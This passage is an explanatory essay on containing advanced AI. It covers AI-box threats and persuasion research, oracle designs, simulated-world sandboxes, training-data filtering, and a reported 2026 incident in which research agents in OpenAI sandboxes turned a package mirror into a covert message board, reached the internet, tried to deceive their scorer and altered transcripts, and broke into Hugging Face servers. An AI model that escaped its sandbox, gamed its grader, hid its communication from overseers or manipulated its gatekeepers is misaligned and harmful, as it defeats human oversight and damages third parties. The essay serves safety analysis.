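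The threat depends on a view about probability. If a million copies and one original all have the same experiences, none of them can tell which they are. The philosopher Adam Elga had argued that in such cases each should consider all the possibilities equally likely. His example was Dr. Evil, a villain who learns that somebody has made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded, with some discomfort, that Dr. Evil should surrender. By the same principle, Armstrong's gatekeeper has about a one in a million chance of being the original, so refusing looks almost certain to lead to torture.

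Many people doubt that the AI could do what it says. An AI that knows a person only from typed messages has far too little information to reconstruct that person's mind, and a boxed computer may not have the capacity to run even one copy. This is a good reply to the threat as stated, though a less exact copy might also be unable to tell that it was a copy. An AI that could simulate its gatekeeper would also have a more effective method than threats, since it could test messages on the copies until one worked.

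Another reply is that only the original gatekeeper controls the door, and the AI cannot torture the original. If a copy agrees to release the AI, the AI stays in the box. This settles the matter for a gatekeeper who cares only about the decision's effects in the real world and not about the copies. It is less convincing for one who believes that the original and the copies will all reason in the same way, because the decision then also determines what happens to the copies.

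The most practical reply is to decide in advance to switch the AI off at the first threat. An AI that can predict this has nothing to gain from making one. Defenders of the argument answer that the AI might first commit itself to carrying out the threat whatever the gatekeeper does, but the gatekeeper has no good way to verify such a commitment and can decline to look at any proof of it. The threat is also strong evidence against release, because an AI prepared to torture millions of people to get out would be extremely dangerous once free. A laboratory can turn this reasoning into a standing rule, so that no individual has to work through the philosophy under pressure.

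### How persuasive current models are

Experiments on political opinion provide better data than the box games, although they measure a milder form of persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

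The most persuasive model in the study, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by almost 12 points. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. In one experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained a month later.

Giving models personal information about the listener added less than half a point to their persuasive effect on average, although common fears about AI persuasion centre on models that know their target intimately. Telling the model to fill its replies with facts and evidence worked much better than telling it to use moral appeals or stories, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about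 6 points to 9 when a second model, trained to predict which reply would change the listener's mind most, chose from at least 12 possible replies.

A persuasive AI is more worrying if people cannot match it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders on ten UK policy questions. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points listeners' opinions shifted, compared with a non-political chat.

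| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual human had an estimated effect as high as the AI's average. Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with people. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

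The AI's advantage came largely from its speed and volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests that capping the length of each message and delaying its delivery would be a simple precaution for a text-only box. The protection would be limited, because the slowed AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

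These participants were members of the public with no duty to resist persuasion, and they lost nothing by changing their minds about a tax policy. A trained gatekeeper expects manipulation, can ask colleagues for advice and refuses by default. An average shift of 12 points on a scale is also weak evidence of how likely one determined person is to take one forbidden action. Knowledge seems to help only modestly, since the AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among listeners who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

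In other respects the experiments understate the problem. Each conversation lasted minutes, but a gatekeeper might work with the same AI for months and come to trust it because it is usually right. The laboratory would also consult the AI on questions it understands better than the staff do, which would make many plausible factual claims especially hard to check. The results therefore apply better to a gatekeeper deciding whether to follow advice than to one deciding whether to open the box. Following advice is part of the job, and nobody has told the gatekeeper always to refuse it.

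### Narrower channels

If long, fluent messages are the danger, a designer can forbid them. Yampolskiy's confinement protocol sets out levels of communication with an AI, from unrestricted conversation, through much narrower formats such as yes-or-no answers, to no communication at all. It favours questions that people could in principle have answered without the AI, so that they can check the answers.

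A choice among k answers carries at most log₂ k bits, where one bit is the information in a single yes or no. A four-way multiple-choice answer carries at most 2 bits, and 20 such answers carry at most 40. A 300-word reply carries well over 1,000 bits, based on Claude Shannon's estimate that ordinary English contains about one bit per letter. Forty bits are equivalent to roughly 40 letters, which is too little for the kind of extended argument that worked in the persuasion experiments.

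The calculation covers only the answers the designer has counted. If the AI may also decline to answer, each question has five outcomes, and 20 questions can carry about 46 bits. If the AI can choose when to reply, the delay also carries information, so the box should release every answer at a fixed time. Even a slightly looser answer format can let out much more information. A choice of "yes", "no" or "undetermined" carries about 1.6 bits per question, while a probability given to three decimal places carries about 10.

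Limiting the number of bits in an answer does not limit its effect, because the reader already has the context that gives the answer its meaning. If a government has prepared a new vaccine and asks an AI only whether to release it, a one-bit reply may affect millions of people without describing the vaccine or arguing for it. Schroeder de Witt's objection to capping leaks applies here too, since an AI that can choose which bits to send will choose the ones that matter most.

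A series of short answers can also steer the people who read them. Suppose a company asks an oracle 20 yes-or-no questions over several years about which products to develop and which to drop. The answers contain only 20 bits, but they select one of 1,048,576 possible paths for the company. Each choice may look sensible when the company makes it. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, restricting the format slows social engineering but does not stop an oracle from pushing human development in a particular direction.

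In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a more precise version of the restricted format, a "low-bandwidth" oracle that must pick from a fixed list of answers people have already judged safe. They assume that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape more than anything else, and, if free to choose its words, could send at least one message that would persuade people to release it. The AI cannot send that message if it is not on the list.

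The AI might still assemble a dangerous message from safe pieces. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half would be short enough to trust, but the two together might form a message that nobody had approved. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require people to check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. The oracle must also maximize only the reward for its current answer, because otherwise a single oracle could spread a dangerous message over its answers to many questions.

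Many questions cannot be split into halves that people can check separately, and the design loses most of its usefulness for these questions. A fixed list can only contain answers that somebody has already thought of. An oracle can choose the most promising of 30 research projects from a list, but it cannot propose a 31st or explain its choice. Getting a one-page proof through yes-or-no questions would take thousands of questions, and the combined answers would give the oracle as much freedom over the message as writing the page directly.

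Even a choice from a list can be hard to judge afterwards. If a funder supports only the project the oracle chose, nobody learns how the others would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding a second project picked at random and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice performs. This doubles the cost and still relies on people to recognise the better project.

### An oracle rewarded when nobody reads its answer

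Forecasts can also change what people do. If an oracle predicts that a share price will rise, investors may buy the share and make the prediction come true. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would then have an incentive to give the forecast most likely to fulfill itself. Limiting the oracle to a fixed list of answers does not prevent this. Armstrong and O'Rorke recommend asking a low-bandwidth oracle only questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it.

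Their other design removes the incentive itself. The "counterfactual" oracle receives a reward only when nobody reads its answer:

1. People ask for a number that they will later be able to measure, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle writes down its forecast.
3. A random device usually lets people read the forecast. In that case the system shuts the oracle down first, with a reward of zero.
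4. Occasionally the device triggers an "erasure". Nobody sees the forecast, and an automatic system waits for the real result and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

If the oracle's forecast is erased before anyone reads it, one suitable reward is −(F − o)², where F is the true value and o is the forecast. The expected reward is highest when o is the oracle's honest expectation of F. If someone reads the forecast, the reward is zero whatever the forecast contains, so the oracle gains nothing from a manipulative message. The oracle does not know in advance whether an erasure will happen, so its best strategy is always to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer.

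Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would make 6 if nobody read a forecast, the counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6, and the company makes 7.8 once people read that prediction. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on published forecasts would do best by predicting 10.5, because publishing that forecast would raise the profit by three quarters, to exactly 10.5 (70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5).

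The counterfactual oracle's error on unread forecasts fell to zero during training, but its error on published ones did not. This inaccuracy results from removing the oracle's incentive to manipulate its readers, and it is an advantage when the forecast is a warning. A city that asks how many people the next flood will kill wants to know how many would die without a warning, so that it can prevent those deaths.

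The design suits a narrow range of questions, because an automatic system that the AI can't tamper with must be able to score the answer. If people ask the oracle whether a medical treatment works, they must test the treatment after an erasure, even though they never saw the oracle's answer. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle could anticipate this and base its forecast on a world in which people read the second one's answer, which would bring back the influence the design is meant to exclude.

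The counterfactual oracle does not limit the length of its answers, so it can give far more detail than a low-bandwidth oracle. But it protects people only from an AI that manipulates them to increase its reward. A truthful forecast can still lead people to make a bad decision, and an AI that had learned some other goal in training would have no reason to follow the scheme.

An erased answer might also be one that people needed. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that avoids this loss by erasing answers only in the "planning world", the model that the AI uses to choose its answer. People can then read every answer in the real world. This requires an AI whose designers can specify the world it plans in, and nobody writes such a specification for a language model trained on text.

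## How would a simulated world contain an AI?

An AI in a text-only box knows that somebody reads its messages. The oracle designs limit what the AI may write, or what it gains by writing, but it can still reason about the reader. A simulated world, if it works, hides the people outside, so as far as the AI can tell, there is nobody there to persuade.

### Chalmers's leakproof world

David Chalmers presented the idea at the Singularity Summit in October 2009. Wood (2009), who was in the audience, reported in the blog post *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* that Chalmers expected AI beyond human level to come from simulated evolution in a virtual environment, and thought this was also the safest route. Chalmers gave four rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills", allow no external input, and go slowly. A red pill, named after the one in *The Matrix*, is anything inside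 the world that lets an inhabitant leave it. People would watch the AIs, but the AIs could not tell how people reacted.

In the paper that followed in 2010, Chalmers compared virtual worlds with robots. A robot competes with people for space and energy and can injure them. An AI in a virtual world can act freely there without acting directly on ours, and people can study it in many environments before deciding whether to let it out. He wanted to keep information from leaking into the virtual world because an AI that had read human texts could model human psychology. It might then behave in ways that led its observers to release it, even if it never communicated with them directly.

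Simulating physics in enough detail for brains to exist inside the world would take enormous computing power. Chalmers described a design that needs less, in which the world has simple physics and the minds run as separate programs, much as in a video game. Inhabitants who investigated their own bodies would presumably find no thinking brain, and he expected them to become Cartesian dualists, who believe that mind and matter are different things. The separation helps containment because an AI that cannot find its own machinery will have trouble modifying it. The AI might still build computers inside the world and create new AIs on them.

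The paper is more pessimistic than Wood's account of the talk. Chalmers concluded that a perfectly leakproof world would be impossible or pointless, because people have to observe it. He also concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to leave a virtual world would almost certainly succeed. He still recommended virtual worlds for the early stages of AI, when he thought people could reasonably expect some time to study the systems without giving them control over our world.

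If the AIs turned out well, Chalmers would lower the barriers gradually, starting with limited communication. Yampolskiy thought people should never release a confined AI, even one they had reason to consider benign. In *The Singularity*, a later reply to his commentators, Chalmers doubts this. He argues that somebody will probably build an unconfined AI eventually, and that it is presumably better if the first one is benign. On this view, the simulated world is a place to test AIs before release, so its value depends on whether their behaviour inside it predicts their behaviour outside.

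### Cannell's design

Jacob Cannell developed the idea in more detail on the forum LessWrong. In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (2010), he proposed raising a community of AIs, loosely modelled on the human brain, who believe they are human and have good reason to believe it. They would not try to escape, because they would not think they were confined. Their operators could pause or rewind the world and listen to any inhabitant's inner monologue. No information would enter the world after it was built, though information could still come out.

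Much of the post is about what the AIs should believe about their origins. In an "atheist world", the designers remove every flaw they can and never make open contact, so the AIs find no evidence of a creator. In a "theistic world", a false god performs miracles and tells the inhabitants to get on with their work. Cannell also suggested changing the world's science so that AI seemed a distant prospect, for example by making brains look more powerful and computers less so. But he wanted the AIs to help invent things such as faster computers, and false science would make them worse at it. He therefore proposed doing brain research in a world where computers lag behind, and computer research in a world where brains are far more powerful.

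By 2022 Cannell was more interested in the AIs as test subjects. The first word of *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", and a simbox is a simulation sandbox. He wants an AI that cares about what other agents value, or at least about their power to shape their own lives. The simbox is where developers find out which designs produce such an AI:

1. Choose an agent architecture, meaning a way of learning and a set of basic drives. It is not yet a mind with any knowledge.
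2. Train agents of this kind from scratch inside the simulated world, so that everything they know comes from there.
3. Use a historical or fantasy setting without computers, and stop before the inhabitants have a scientific revolution.
4. Place the agents among others, score how altruistically they behave, and see how capable they become.
5. Compare architectures across many worlds, improve the best ones and repeat.
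6. Train the chosen architecture again outside the simbox, this time with knowledge of our world.

Cannell hopes that increasingly complex runs will show how altruism changes as a design gets larger and more capable. However, the AI deployed in our world will usually be a new individual with a different education, so only its architecture will have passed the test.

A later post, *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier*, written after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, calls for a few very large open-source projects of this kind, perhaps three, and describes billions of dollars as a reasonable price. It treats religion as a risk, as well as computers, because an AI that expects a god to judge it may behave well out of fear and stop when it loses its faith. The post therefore proposes keeping our religious texts out of the simbox and supplying a made-up one, by a creator who looks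 in every 500 years or so, never interferes and offers no afterlife.

### An AI that knows of no gatekeeper

A reader of the 2010 post predicted that the AI would talk its creators into releasing it. Cannell replied that it was strange to expect this of an AI that did not believe in creators.

That answer holds only while the AI remains ignorant. Chalmers warned that quirks in a world's design could reveal its makers. Another reader of *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* argued that a world that looks undesigned has to grow out of very simple laws, and that nobody has the computing power to run such laws from the beginning up to a civilisation. If the designers take shortcuts, the inhabitants may find traces of those shortcuts. Cannell replied that the simulation need only start a few generations back, and that creatures whose senses had developed inside the world would take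 its peculiarities for granted.

Yudkowsky's parable *That Alien Message* illustrates his view of how much a mind could infer from slight evidence. In it, humanity receives coded signals from outside its universe, and its statisticians, cryptographers and physicists work on them. Cannell objected that the story depends on the outsiders revealing themselves, which the designers of a sealed world would never do.

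He also made a more general argument using the game Pac-Man. The game's rules explain everything an agent inside it will ever see. Countless stories about an outer universe would also fit those observations, including the true one, in which apes evolved into programmers, but nothing the agent sees favours that story over the others. Even an unlimited intelligence should therefore accept the simplest explanation, that nothing exists outside the game.

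This is convincing for Pac-Man, but less so for a world with languages, customs and a written history, where a designer might be the simplest explanation for so much arbitrary detail. An AI also doesn't need evidence to become suspicious. Plenty of people take seriously the idea that our own universe is a simulation. Cannell said in the same discussion that it probably is, but that we cannot find out much about what lies outside. That may be enough to protect the barrier, but it does not make the test reliable, because an AI that merely thinks somebody might be watching, as some current models do when they recognise an evaluation, has a reason to behave well just in case.

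Agents may also find bugs. Video game players have discovered serious ones in games such as *Super Mario World*, and a reader of the 2022 post expected any curious and capable agent to do the same. Cannell considers a *Matrix*-style breakout bad science fiction. His early worlds would be too primitive and short-lived for much experimenting, and he expects neural networks to generate later ones, correct anomalies and, if necessary, rewind time. The agents would have trouble telling a glitch in the world from a glitch in their own perception. But operators can only rewind faults they have noticed, and the reader thought an ordinary game engine would probably be more consistent. The writer Gwern, commenting under Wood's report, doubted that anyone could leave such a world alone, since growing an AI in it would require constant data and intervention from outside. A bug in the world would still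 not let an agent out by itself, provided that the world runs inside the other layers, such as a virtual machine on an isolated computer.

People may give away the secret themselves. In the open-source proposal, human operators play some of the characters and type orders to the AI to see whether it obeys. To an AI that thinks much faster, these characters would seem very slow and often absent, so the world needs a backstory to explain them. The proposal also recommends that at least three people watch every conversation, in case the AI manipulates the one who is typing. This precaution is sensible, but it is needed because the AI's words are reaching people again. The operators are in much the same position as a gatekeeper, except that the AI does not know who they are.

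### Observing conduct in a small world

A text-only box shows researchers what an AI writes when it knows someone will read it. In a simulated world, they could also see what it does when it has an opportunity, such as whether it keeps a promise to someone who can no longer help it. *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier* compares the AI to a class of children after the teacher has left. It proposes letting an AI grow more powerful than the characters who give it orders, then checking whether it still obeys them. If it killed them, that approach to alignment would have failed and the developers could start again. Other AIs would have everyday jobs, such as running a chain of bakeries for profit while remaining loyal to the human characters. Tripwires would pause the world if a character died or if the AI's use of computing power jumped without explanation.

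A simulated world may lack the detail needed to show how an AI would behave in ours. One reviewer of Cannell's 2022 post pointed out that an AI in a world of villages, with few resources in sight, might be less ambitious than it would be in our world. A more realistic world would improve the test, but it would also give the AI more information. Cannell answers that scenery needs little compute, because nearly all of a simulation's compute goes to the minds in it, and games already generate huge universes and unlimited numbers of simple background characters.

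A bigger map solves only part of this problem. A low-tech world deliberately leaves out things our world offers an AI, including computers to copy itself onto and AI research to take part in. Developers therefore can't see whether an AI would spread to a thousand servers. A related objection is that self-improvement is hard to simulate. If an agent brews a potion that doubles its intelligence, the developers would have to make it twice as intelligent. But an advanced AI may already be using most of their computing power, and if they knew of a better algorithm, they would have used it from the start. Cannell thinks the brain is already close to the most efficient design, so there may not be much improvement left to simulate. If he is wrong, the simbox will be weakest at testing self-improvement, which is the case that worries people most.

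Even an AI's conquest of its simulated world can be hard to interpret. Cannell accepts that a benevolent agent might conquer the world to stop a malevolent one from doing so, and says the real test is what it does afterwards. Researchers would then have to let the simulation continue after the conquest and judge the AI's motives, which is the same problem they face with an AI today.

The hardest step is moving the AI from the simulated world to ours. The open-source proposal assumes that doing what somebody else wants depends little on the physics or appearance of the surroundings, so an AI that obeys in all of a million different situations will probably obey outside as well. By the usual statistical rule, a million successes and no failures would put the failure rate below about three in a million, but only for situations like those in the test. On release the AI learns that computers exist,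 that it is an AI, and that its whole life was a test, none of which it learns in an ordinary run of the simbox.

A reader raised a similar objection about programming, which the AI would first encounter after its release. The author replied that an AI which had truly learned to do what people want would keep doing it, and that the simbox would at least eliminate the approaches that fail inside it. The second reply is much stronger, because a design that turns against weaker characters in a simulated medieval village is a bad candidate for our world, even if treating them well may not show that a design is safe.

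### The price of another try

Developers of most technologies learn from failure. The same post gives the example of SpaceX, whose first rocket failed three times before it succeeded on the fourth attempt. If an AI powerful enough to take over goes wrong in the real world, its developers may not get a second attempt. In a simulated world, they could watch a takeover, change the design and restart. They can restart an AI in a text-only box too, but each run exposes the staff to more messages from a system that knows they are there.

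Cannell argues that these retries would need almost no extra computing power. If developers need N training runs to arrive at a good AGI design, they need them with or without a simbox, and each run uses the same computing power either way. The simbox adds only a final run with real-world knowledge, for a total of N + 1. For an AI the size of a human brain, he assumes 10¹⁶ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 30 years of experience. He priced the total of 10²⁵ operations at less than $10 million.

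A critic replied that the main expense is the training data. AI developers avoid much of this expense because people have already written the material. In a sealed world, developers couldn't use most of it and would have to recreate the process that produced it, which would be closer to simulating a civilisation than a single agent. They would also need many worlds and datasets to learn which design features made the difference.

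Cannell disagreed, because he expects AGI to learn from its own experience, as people do. He assumed that it would need about 20 years of experience, which a hundred copies could gain in about ten weeks by learning in parallel and pooling what they learned. Sharing one set of learned connections among many agents also saves memory, which he considers scarcer than processing power, so a simbox would have a population of agents without extra effort. As evidence he cited VPT, an AI that reached an expert level at the game Minecraft after the equivalent of ten years of play. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI trained VPT mainly on videos of human players, and a sealed world would exclude that kind of human record.

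### Models that have already read about us

In the same exchange, Cannell asked his critic to set aside large language models and consider DeepMind's path, in which agents learn from scratch in increasingly rich games. A simbox is a natural place to train such agents. But the most capable AI systems since then have been built on large language models, whose training starts with an enormous amount of human writing.

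This breaks the central assumption of the design, because such a model knows about our world before anyone contains it. It may well have read about simboxes too, since the proposals are on public websites. Developers can put it in a medieval village and tell it that it is a blacksmith, but it will be playing a part. The village still limits what the model can do, but the model can infer that there is a human gatekeeper outside, even though none appears in the simulation.

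Developers could instead train a language model on text that leaves out the present-day world. Several groups have recently tried something close to this, though to study history, forecasting or AI itself rather than to contain an AI. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a "vintage" model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), trained only on text from before 1931. They measured the probability the model assigned to short descriptions of historical events. According to the passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, that probability fell for events after the cutoff, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

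Withholding knowledge therefore works to a measurable degree, but an average like this could easily miss a few leaked facts, and containment may depend on a few facts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that some later knowledge got through despite extensive filtering. One cause was a small fault in the catalogue data, which meant that long-running periodicals that started before 1913 could pass the filter with all their later volumes. Better dating would fix that error. A subtler leak, such as social attitudes from after 1913, would be harder to find, because someone has to question the model on the relevant topics and judge its answers.

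A model's later training needs the same care as its first. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) deals with models that first learn from a large body of text and then from example conversations that teach them to follow instructions. For any item r in a test, the leak indicator is

t_r = max(t_r^pre, t_r^ift),

where t_r^pre is 1 if the item was in the first body of text and 0 if it was not, and t_r^ift does the same for the instruction data. One leak at either stage makes the total 1. The researchers began with a model trained on dated text and also screened the conversations, keeping those that somebody could have written with only the knowledge available before 2000.

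Talkie had a third stage, described in its model card, *talkie 1930 13b base hf*. The developers took its instruction data from old etiquette manuals, encyclopedias, letter-writing guides and poetry collections, then improved its answers by reinforcement learning, with another language model as the judge. If the judge was trained on modern text, its preferences can introduce modern expectations into a model that wasn't. The open-source simbox has a similar weakness, since its author wants paid writers to produce the training text with the help of language models.

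*Deep Ignorance* (2025) compares models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with and without filtering the training data for knowledge that could help somebody make biological weapons. The filtering made the models resistant to later tampering. Filtering in several stages did less harm to general knowledge than filtering in one stage, but was slightly worse at keeping out the hazardous material. A simbox would have to remove far more than one branch of biology, because references to computers, AI and the modern world appear in almost everything people have written recently. Filtering the training data also doesn't affect what a model reads or works out during the test itself.

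Old text is scarce, too. Talkie's developers had 260 billion tokens. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a collection of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. It also lists two other large projects: Ranke-4B, a family of models trained on 80 billion tokens with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as talkie had. Writing new text for a fictional world would avoid the shortage, but the open-source proposal calls for three people to check every piece of it. For three people to each read a collection the size of talkie's at 250 words a minute would take about 20,000 years of full-time work in total.

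It is also harder to tell how capable such a model is. *A Language Model from 1913* describes an attempt to adapt a modern benchmark by keeping only 5,362 questions on fairly timeless topics such as cooking, fishing and the care of animals, but the style of the language still strongly influenced the scores. A developer who tested a simbox agent in modern English might badly underestimate it, which is dangerous when the test is used to decide how much containment the agent needs.

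A vintage model might make a reasonable inhabitant for a low-tech world, since its early cutoff keeps computers and language models out of its training text. But it would still learn a great deal about how to influence people. English text from before 1931 includes textbooks on the psychology of advertising, as well as a translation of Karel Čapek's play about robots that rebel against their makers. The model might also work out some of the missing knowledge by reasoning. *A Language Model from 1913* mentions an "Einstein test" of whether an AI trained only on the science of an earlier time could make a later discovery such as general relativity. Researchers would celebrate a model that passed, but its success would be bad news for anyone relying on its ignorance to contain it.

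### The ethics of simulated test subjects

Cannell's method involves raising minds, deceiving them about the nature of their world, and discarding unsatisfactory designs. If the agents have no experiences, this is ordinary software testing. But Chalmers is sympathetic to the view that machines that appear conscious will almost certainly be conscious, and he wrote in a 2010 paper that switching off a world of conscious AIs would be a form of genocide. He suggested leaving unwanted AIs in isolation and slowing their clock so that researchers could move on to other systems in other worlds, though each new trial would then leave another population to maintain.

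Martin Budden, replying to Wood, objected to the confinement itself, calling it repugnant to cage an intelligence however comfortable the cage. He added that AIs raised in isolation would probably regard people as jailers, whereas AIs that grew up in contact with us might think of us as rather dim-witted parents. Wood answered that people would come to feel uneasy about constraining or closing any sufficiently intelligent program, not just a simulated one, and that this was a reason to reflect more while building such programs.

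Cannell faced the objection in 2010, when a reader accused him of putting an entire civilisation into a jar for economic gain. He admitted that he had not considered the moral implications and called them complex. He added that many people hope to have their own minds uploaded into designed virtual worlds, and that nobody has moral qualms about creating simple game worlds for fun, although that would have to change at some point. The comparison with uploading leaves out consent, since a person who uploads would know what the new world was and would have chosen to live there.

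*A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier* lists the mistreatment of simulated minds among its possible failures, compares it to testing drugs on animals, and asks for a public debate. A reader asked the author to imagine a compassionate person, raised to value the people of one world, who is taken out of it and learns that its makers destroyed everyone of the same kind who did not behave as they wished. Such an AI could turn against people at the moment of release, after passing every test. In response, the author added revenge to the list of failures. The proposed safeguard is to have human-controlled characters lie to AIs, insult them and terminate some of them inside the simbox, to check that the others stay loyal, much as society expects police officers to keep their tempers after a colleague is murdered. These tests would give the AIs more to resent. Using agents that are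 unlikely to be conscious would avoid the problem, but nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, and Cannell's agents learn in a way modelled on the human brain.

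## Where have real test sandboxes failed?

Cannell's simbox is a proposal, but laboratories run AI agents in software sandboxes every day. Several of these sandboxes failed in 2026, mostly during tests of hacking skill, and the organisations involved published detailed accounts of what went wrong.

### Why a sandbox needs shared services

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions, such as editing a presentation. In training, an agent attempts a task in its sandbox, a grader scores the result, and the model learns to repeat whatever earned a high score. In an evaluation, researchers only record the score.

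Agents often need software that the sandbox lacks. For example, an agent analysing an unusual type of data file may first have to install a package that can read it. Programmers normally download packages from public registries, but giving the sandbox access to a public registry connects it to the outside.

OpenAI therefore ran a package mirror inside its own network, using a commercial product called Artifactory. The mirror fetched packages from the internet and supplied them to the sandboxes. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, this reduced direct contact with the outside and made installation more reliable. Some tasks could also use a web cache, which retrieved internet content under central controls.

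A package mirror moves the internet connection out of the sandbox but doesn't eliminate it. The mirror has to be online to fetch new packages, and every sandbox has to be able to send it requests, so an agent's isolation depends on the mirror. Many of OpenAI's sandboxes also used the same login.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The trouble began in training, about two months before anyone outside OpenAI knew. In May 2026 the company was starting to train several research models that it did not intend to release, including one designed for persistence and collaboration between agents. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent kept trying, and it left a file on the mirror during a failed attempt to reach the internet through it.

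Four days later another agent, which also lacked a file it needed, left a note in the mirror asking other agents to upload it. From 13 May others found such notes and added their own, and the mirror became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate. Their shared login already let them write to the mirror, so they did not have to exploit a flaw to do this. By 26 May some agents had used information from the board to help find a flaw that let them reach the internet through the mirror.

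An internal OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a day after agents gained administrator control of the mirror, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and recognised that its agents were using the mirror as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the evaluation.

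On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the mirror. The security team rebuilt it and reported a flaw to the manufacturer. The rebuild incidentally erased the message board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the improvised board or understand the significance of the agents' communication.

In the evaluation, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string of data, the "flag". OpenAI ran it without the safeguards of its public products to measure the models' full ability. On 8 July agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board in the rebuilt mirror.

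Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used this board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority joined the board.

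Many of those that did were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag, so they kept looking for a way to deceive it. Some experimented with altering their own transcripts.

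OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The agents gained nothing in either case, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its flag.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They obtained credentials for its databases and messaging platform, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. They also used login details that customers of several services had accidentally exposed online, and took over someone's application on the cloud platform Modal. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

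The attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, without anyone at OpenAI stopping it. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alarm about OpenAI's own systems finally prompted the investigation that linked them to the incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later.

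The figures for the message board are estimates. Wijk and colleagues, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI also set the period they could examine, and they concentrated on 7 to 13 July. The account of events in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI alone, although the company had little reason to invent missed warnings.

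### A covert channel between sandboxes

Each sandbox was designed to be isolated. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls correctly blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through the mirror, a large commercial program with its own internet connection and several undiscovered flaws. Lampson's rule of transitivity, which was meant for this situation, would have required OpenAI to confine the mirror as well.

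The message board broke the isolation between agents. It was a covert channel in the sense that nobody had intended the mirror for conversation. In Lampson's classification it would be a storage channel, a kind that Lipner thought designers could close with little effort. Wijk and colleagues point out that the manufacturer did not design the mirror to keep its users' activity separate. Agents could see that others were installing packages even before any of them left a message. Giving every sandbox its own read-only copy of the packages would have removed the shared place to write, but would have required more storage and maintenance.

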